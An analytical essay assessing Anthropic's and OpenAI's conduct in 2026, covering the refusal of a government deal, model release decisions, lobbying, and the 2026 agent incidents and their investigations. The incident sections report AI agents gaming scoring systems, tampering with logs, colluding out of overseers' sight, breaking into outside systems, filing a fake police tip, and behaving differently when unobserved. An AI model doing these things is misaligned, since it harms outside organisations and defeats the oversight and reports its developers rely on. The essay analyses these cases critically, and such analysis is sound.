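OpenAI's deal is the best available evidence of what a different company would have done, although OpenAI made its choice after Anthropic had left an opening. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic commercially by keeping its staff, since many had joined because of its principles and some might have left if it had given in. Mowshowitz suspects that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases on Amodei's list. If fear of losing staff did influence this decision,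 then Anthropic was constrained by its claim to be responsible, because the claim had attracted employees whom it would have been risky to disappoint.

### When a later gain weakens the evidence

Anthropic's refusal shows what its leaders valued and expected at the time. If they did not expect it to bring in new customers, that gain could not have been their reason, even though critics can point to it and say that the refusal was no sacrifice.

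Suppose a refusal costs a company $2 billion and has some chance of bringing in $5 billion from admiring customers.

| Chance of the gain, as the company saw it | Expected result | Would a company that cares only about money refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 5 − 2 = −$1.5 billion | No |
| 60% | 0.60 × 5 − 2 = +$1 billion | Yes |

If the customers do come, the company ends up $3 billion richer in both rows. In the top row, its refusal is still good evidence that it cared about something besides money, because a company that cared only about money would have accepted the contract. In the bottom row, such a company would have refused too, so the refusal is poor evidence.

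Outsiders seldom know which row a company was in, but a gain makes the bottom row more likely. Someone who thought the two rows equally likely before seeing the gain should then put the chance of the bottom row at 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86%. A gain therefore weakens a signal somewhat when outsiders don't know what the company expected. Better evidence of its expectations, such as an internal forecast or a warning it gave investors beforehand, can restore the signal's strength.

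The evidence suggests that Anthropic was closer to the top row in February 2026. It could have predicted some public sympathy, but the government was threatening its access to customers and suppliers, and new app users would hardly have made up for losing that access. Anthropic and all its competitors then learned from the episode that people may reward a company for standing on principle. That reward would be easier to foresee next time, so later sacrifices of this kind are weaker evidence than the first.

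### The staged release of Mythos

Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. The models were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to several dozen organisations, including large technology companies and a bank, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. Amodei said the delay allowed Anthropic to build stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and that many companies secured their systems in the meantime.

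He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That matters in an industry where customers quickly move to a better model. But his estimate depends on how many customers a full release would have won and when competitors would have caught up, and nobody can observe either.

The limited release also benefited Anthropic in ways it could easily have foreseen. Some of the world's largest companies tried the model first, and calling it too dangerous for the public advertised how capable it was. A company short of computing power might have reserved an expensive new model for a few large customers anyway. In April OpenAI also restricted a cybersecurity model to users it had vetted. It may have been copying Anthropic, as the race-to-the-top theory predicts, or both companies may have wanted to avoid blame for a wave of attacks. The staged release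 is therefore weaker evidence of unusual care than the refusal in February.

Holding back the model also protected people only as far as Anthropic could control who used it. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. That breach counts against the company's security, although a general release would have given far more people access. Amodei conceded that the release "could have gone better" in some ways.

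### Two essays on pacing

In the first of his pacing essays, on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers.

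He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because in 2023 nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to show the faults that mattered. He argued that current models do show them, and that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

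Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This may make the plan more likely to succeed, but it also means that Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would benefit the leader. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, whatever its leaders believed.

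In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier. He also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law or its rivals. It would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models more capable. It would also withhold some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

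The law he wants would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in this way. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, and work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and that the essay mentions no outside check on whether the company waits the full 14 days. A published log of which projects used the new model during that time would answer much of this objection.

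### The six-week delay and the share price

The delay of at least six weeks was the larger sacrifice. According to WPXI, Amodei said it would let Anthropic improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that he would extend it if progress was not good enough by January. He said no particular security incident had prompted it. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay gave up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

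Delaying pretraining has had little effect on Anthropic's current sales. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November. The delay affects products that customers would not have seen for months, and Anthropic may recover some of the time by working faster once pretraining begins.

Anthropic had probably decided on the delay weeks before Amodei announced it in November. Its prospectus of 26 October described a delay of more than a month, also in pretraining a new frontier model, to guard against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Anthropic has not confirmed that the two delays are the same, but the length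 and timing fit.

If the delay Anthropic disclosed in October was the same one described in the 30 November essay, the decision to delay deserves more credit than the announcement. In October Anthropic was about to sell shares for the first time, and it warned that the delay might hurt buyers. Companies must disclose such risks, so the warning took little courage, but it makes it less likely that Anthropic delayed training in the hope of raising its share price. By 30 November investors already knew about the risk, and the essay could bring Anthropic public credit for the decision.

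Buying by index funds may have caused much of the 15.9% rise in the shares that day, to $106.45. More than a week earlier, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported that the index company MSCI would add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the day's rise came later, as the funds' deadline approached.

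Anthropic's share price also moved sharply without an essay to prompt it. The German finance site finanzen.net reported in *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) that the shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below their issue price of $83. By the last close before the essay, they had recovered to about $92, up 24%. On 3 December they rose 8.3% to $121.04, as the Nasdaq exchange announced that it would add Anthropic to its main index.

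The rise on 30 November is therefore weak evidence that the delay was profitable, and even weaker evidence that Anthropic expected it to be. The best reason to doubt the signal is that the delay cost so little in the short run. OpenAI had also paused some of its training that summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the delay does not clearly set Anthropic apart from its main rival. OpenAI was responding to its own serious failure, whereas Amodei described Anthropic's decision as a precaution. That difference favours Anthropic only if its earlier security problems had not already made a delay necessary.

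### State laws on AI safety

Lobbying is a different kind of evidence, because an effective safety law also restrains the company that asks for it. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state to act against them before a catastrophe. That July Anthropic asked legislators to drop much of this early enforcement and rely more on liability after harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its proposals. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not ask him to sign it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

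Anthropic was friendlier to the bill that followed, SB 53, and endorsed it in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. Amodei told Calvin that the company had argued for a stronger version and that doing so was politically dangerous. A few weeks later, the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, so the danger was real. But Anthropic could comply fairly easily, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and Anthropic already published a framework.

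New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on developers. In June 2025 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, rejected the criticism. Anthropic welcomed the law after the state enacted an amended version that December. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards.

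*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion site, accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying to "kill and water down" rules that employees of all the major AI companies had publicly supported. The charge of watering down has some basis in SB 1047, since Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and got some of it. The charge of killing fits SB 1047 badly, because after the changes Anthropic told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm, and a company trying to kill it would have been better off saying nothing.

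### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was privately circulating a 37-page draft bill in Congress, and the company confirmed it the same day. The draft was based on a framework Anthropic had published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covered only companies that make very large models and either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

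Under the draft bill Anthropic pitched, developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would inspect them regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that developers could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

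The dispute was mostly about who could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to do so, and the request would have to go to a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

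Calvin was angriest about the combined effect of two provisions. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft appeared to stop states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and made it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. The draft would require the judge to consider the harm to the developer from stopping the model, but not the harm from letting it run. Calvin thought the bill would protect the country less well than existing law does.

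Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing a bill at all. He thought it handled evaluators' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer, but was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new rules. He also criticised it for not requiring the government to license evaluators. Without licences, evaluators might compete for business by being lenient.

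Bullock also defended the draft's limits on federal power, arguing that a president hostile to one company could abuse that power. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this. Besides the ban in February, the government had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. That worry helps explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but not why it wanted preemption. Distrust of the federal government is a reason to leave states their own powers, and the draft took some of those away.

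Anthropic's framework is the best evidence against the draft. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Bores quoted the framework's condition that Congress should preempt state law only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in some places weaker than existing state laws. If he was right, Anthropic was asking Congress to preempt state law with a weaker regime than the company had said preemption required.

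### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics two days after the leak. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, he said congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised new wording clarifying that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress would not pass a safety law that left state rules untouched.

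Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency, but also to guard against abuse. He agreed that the standard of proof could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because a disaster with frontier AI might be irreversible.

Cimino said, correctly, that the draft's thresholds for damage and deaths came from California law. But SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose, while the draft used them to set the point at which the government could ask a court to stop a model. A high threshold does much less harm in a disclosure rule than in an emergency rule. The Hugging Face attack would have fallen far below it. Cimino also pointed out that the draft would have required developers to report a model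 that broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems, and that it would have let courts stop the internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement on earlier rules, though he still thought the bill was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

A company less careful than Anthropic would also have welcomed a law that overrode state rules and made federal intervention difficult. The preemption clause is therefore evidence of ordinary commercial interest, even if Anthropic's staff thought it was a necessary compromise. The duties to test models and give evaluators access are evidence against such a motive, although they would have burdened Anthropic less than they would a competitor that did not already do these things.

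Amodei took a different position in his November essay, writing in passages quoted by thezvi that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote it for legislators, not the public. But six weeks before the essay appeared, Cimino had promised to change the preemption language, so Amodei may have been describing a real change that the critics had forced. He names no sponsor or bill text for the speed limit he proposes, and he does not settle which areas of state law he would still let Congress override.

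## The agent incidents of 2026 and outside investigators

In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the companies were testing how dangerous theirs were. Dario Amodei chose the subject of his essays on pacing, but neither he nor Sam Altman chose these failures, so what their companies admitted, how soon and to whom is some of the best evidence of how candid they are.

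### When the companies found out and whom they told

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. That prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, where it found three break-ins and later a fourth. The table also includes a smaller incident that became known in the autumn.

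| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 7–13 July | 20 July, though one team saw signs of trouble in late May | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| Three Claude models and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, but it had not reached one of them by 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
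| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | The week of 9 October | Anthropic and the police, 9 October |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and published its account a week later. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic could probably have kept them quiet, at least for a time, so the disclosure is fairly good evidence of candour. OpenAI's admission of 21 July is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

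But Anthropic had not been looking before then. It called its search "proactive", although the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure and the earliest break-in it found was about three months old. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Amodei that nothing suggested "Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents on their own". He also pointed out that OpenAI had missed a chance. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw in late May that the models were communicating without permission, but nobody warned the rest of the company what this meant. The agents later gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that hardly monitors its tests can have few failures to disclose, even if it is honest about all those it knows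 of.

Anthropic's first count was also incomplete. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs but missed some others that had internet access, including the one with the January break-in. It found these in August while gathering records for METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its first Risk Report, so preparing for an outside review exposed the gap before the review began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to recognise Claude's misconduct.

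On 9 October the company disclosed further cases, which it considered less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police claiming knowledge of an unsolved homicide. Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic's report did not name the outside organisations, at the request of some of them. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reported that a State Department spokesman said the company's agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, on the department's website.

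Outsiders found some of the incidents. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI had admitted that its agents interacted in unintended ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to the Russian news site The Insider, the research laboratory Transluce also recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website by agents that appeared to be linked to OpenAI.

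### What investigators could examine at OpenAI

OpenAI published the findings of its own investigation on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a joint report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, to its offices for a total of six days.

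*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

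These findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, and the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI did not dispute the main point in its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It conceded that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

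The investigation's main weakness was its scope. OpenAI decided which days counted as part of the incident. The joint report starts earlier, on 26 June, but that is still a month after the first warning signs. The investigation also covered the agents' behaviour but not the decisions of OpenAI's managers, so the investigators could tell the public a good deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but little about why nobody acted on the warning in May. A board would need to ask about that inaction before deciding whether an executive had been careless.

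Rep. Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Other critics complained that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes, has to an airline. Critics also noticed that OpenAI's own report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas the joint report quoted it at length.

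METR has argued for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, it says a thorough one needs permission to run all the models involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and a search of the training data for signs of similar behaviour. Investigators might also need to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can establish basic facts sooner. Six weeks after the attack, the public knew much more than it would have learned from OpenAI alone.

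### What Anthropic told Congress

In its July account, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other and left an internet connection open while telling the models they had none. According to Anthropic, the models thought the real systems they found were part of an exercise. Its evidence was mostly what the models had written in their reasoning.

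On 10 August, Casar and 21 other members of the House of Representatives sent Amodei a letter with 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They pointed to a weakness in Anthropic's explanation by citing the company's own research, which had found that models often leave what influences them out of their written reasoning. The members asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated beliefs in any other way and, if not, why it was so confident.

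Anthropic replied by letter on 24 August that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (quoted by Mowshowitz). A week later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said publicly that it believed the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. An Anthropic researcher called the letter's wording a mistake.

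A fuller assessment on 9 September withdrew the original explanation. Anthropic wrote that, in retrospect, it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

The company had by then run what it calls resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model partway through the record of an incident, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model more readily acknowledged that it might be doing real harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed it. Mythos 5 was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

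The experiments also undermined a second reassurance. In July Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped after identifying its target as real, which was consistent with newer models behaving better. When researchers reran that incident, the model continued the attack more often than not, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Two later models did behave better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, taking seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

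The sentence Anthropic sent to Congress is defensible on a narrow reading. The company still says it found no sign of a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task, and recklessness in pursuit of a task is arguably not a misaligned goal. But few members of Congress would have drawn that distinction, and a reader would naturally have concluded that the models were sound. Anthropic attributed its July claims to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That excuse is reasonable for an account published a week after the discovery, but weaker for a letter written a month after it, when, as Casar noted, the company was already running follow-up experiments whose results it did not share.

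Anthropic still deserves credit for the correction. It came 16 days after the letter and weeks before the company asked the public to buy shares. In it, Anthropic told the public that its models had misbehaved in ways its pre-release checks had not predicted. Anthropic also published the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check the analysis.

In his reply of 2 September, Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. It had not said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its permitted limits, or whether anyone had warned that such incidents were likely. He set a deadline of 15 September. But companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress, and Casar's party was in the minority in the House, so it could not subpoena the company.

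### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and in mid-October the company gave six METR employees company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators may not see customers' data, legally privileged material, or details of the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

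The right to publish was harder to agree on. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could say, because they feared for their trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a clear improvement, because Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its first review of a Risk Report.

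Other evaluators have much weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level that will let evaluators see more than SecureBio does and publish without approval. It has also announced work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

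Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies. Evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. These conditions are stricter than those in the draft bill Anthropic was circulating that month, which would have let developers pay their evaluators. METR still depends on Anthropic for access to unreleased models, which it cannot easily get elsewhere and could lose if it fell out with the company.

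Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he wrote, in comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

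Bank examiners also differ from METR in that their authority comes from the law, so a bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. Anthropic selected METR and wrote the terms with it. In Bovens's sense, METR can now question the company and judge it in public, which is more than any outsider could do a year earlier, but it cannot impose consequences. It depends on regulators, customers or the board to act on what it publishes.

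OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, but METR's published work inside the company that autumn was much narrower. A report of 22 October, listed in METR's *Updates*, describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. The report shows that OpenAI will let outsiders test a safeguard and report its weaknesses, but two people on a fixed assignment cannot investigate whatever worries them, as embedded staff can.

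### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR also studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which matters to Amodei's credibility because he was asking the industry to slow down. METR conducted the study between 12 August and 29 October and published it on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, shared results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

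The researchers found that Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

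METR estimated that the use of AI in Anthropic's research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. In the example, AI would account for about 7 of the 9 extra points a year. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

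In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had replied without much thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. It also noted that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may overstate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no convincing sign that anything would slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

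Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made the study harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His other reason was to protect a commercial advantage. The risk he described may well be real, but a company that wanted to protect such an advantage would also have a motive to claim it.

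METR had six days at OpenAI and could publish nearly everything that mattered to its conclusions. Although it had eleven weeks at Anthropic, readers have to take its word for much of what it saw there. McCandlish said the Anthropic study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The evaluators' agreement sets narrower categories of material that can be removed from what they publish. If they look at the same question again, they will find out whether this lets them show more of their evidence.

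Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting a study that could embarrass its chief executive. But it took less of a risk than it may seem, because a doubling of speed would give legislators a reason for concern that Amodei could cite in support of a slowdown, and an investor deciding whether to buy the shares would probably have welcomed it.

### Consequences for the people in charge

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI quarantined the research model that had driven the attack and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Casar asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs until METR had finished investigating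 the break-ins. Anthropic had already resumed most of the training it had paused by the end of August. It announced its agreement with METR, which would run for an initial eight weeks, on 9 September.

Amodei took responsibility for the letter to Congress in his October reply to Nathan Calvin. On the break-ins, Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture" and would approach the repairs as if the fault were entirely its own rather than partly Irregular's. Engineers use blameless reviews because people report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, and the method has a good record in aviation. It suits a technician who misread a setting better than an executive who sets priorities. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but its tests still relied largely on a single layer of defence. Someone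 senior either decided this was enough or failed to decide whether it was, and the company's accounts do not identify that person.

The 22 members of Congress called for hearings and a full investigation but could not order them, because they were Democrats in a Republican House. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has the legal power to demand documents. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seeks penalties from OpenAI and its foundation. There seem to be no reports that either company dismissed an executive over the incidents, or that any executive has paid a penalty.

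On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify those affected by security incidents involving their models and to deal with the causes. Even if this requirement had been in force in January, it would have done little for those whose systems Claude broke into that month, because Anthropic did not know about the break-in until August.

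## Independent ratings of whether companies keep their commitments

An investigation of one company cannot show whether it is more careful than its competitors. Three groups have each rated many AI companies on the same questions. Anthropic came first in two of the ratings and a close second in the third, with scores ranging from 35% to 80%.

### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (have people attack or misuse them to find dangers), protect model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

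Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they turned into 30 yes-or-no questions. They used only what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, so a company that published nothing on a question scored the same as one that had not kept its promise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

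OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic, which emphasizes its carefulness more than any of the others, came second with 24. Google had 23 and Microsoft 22. The average was about 53%, and Apple got only 4 points. The order of the top two means little, because they were one point apart and the two scorers had initially disagreed about an average of seven questions per company.

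The ranking also depends on which pledges a reader cares about. Three of the six points Anthropic missed were for supporting research on problems such as climate change, training students and workers, and teaching the public about AI. On the 19 questions about red-teaming, sharing information, security, reports of flaws from outsiders and public reporting, Anthropic scored 18, OpenAI 16 and Google 13. However, Anthropic received four points by default on labelling AI-generated images and sound, because its models produced neither. Without those four questions, OpenAI has 21 points out of 26, Anthropic 20 and Google 19. Both selections are defensible, so a supporter or a critic could easily pick one after seeing the result.

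The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this pledge, 17% and 22.9%, and the whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company. They give Palantir all three points in their tables but list it in their text among eleven companies that got none. Three yes-or-no decisions about one company therefore change the average by about six percentage points. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws in AI systems.

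### One question from evidence to score

Scoring at least one of the 30 questions required judgment. The companies had promised that their red-teaming would give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; models using tools or controlling physical systems; models copying themselves; and societal harms such as discrimination. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all five.

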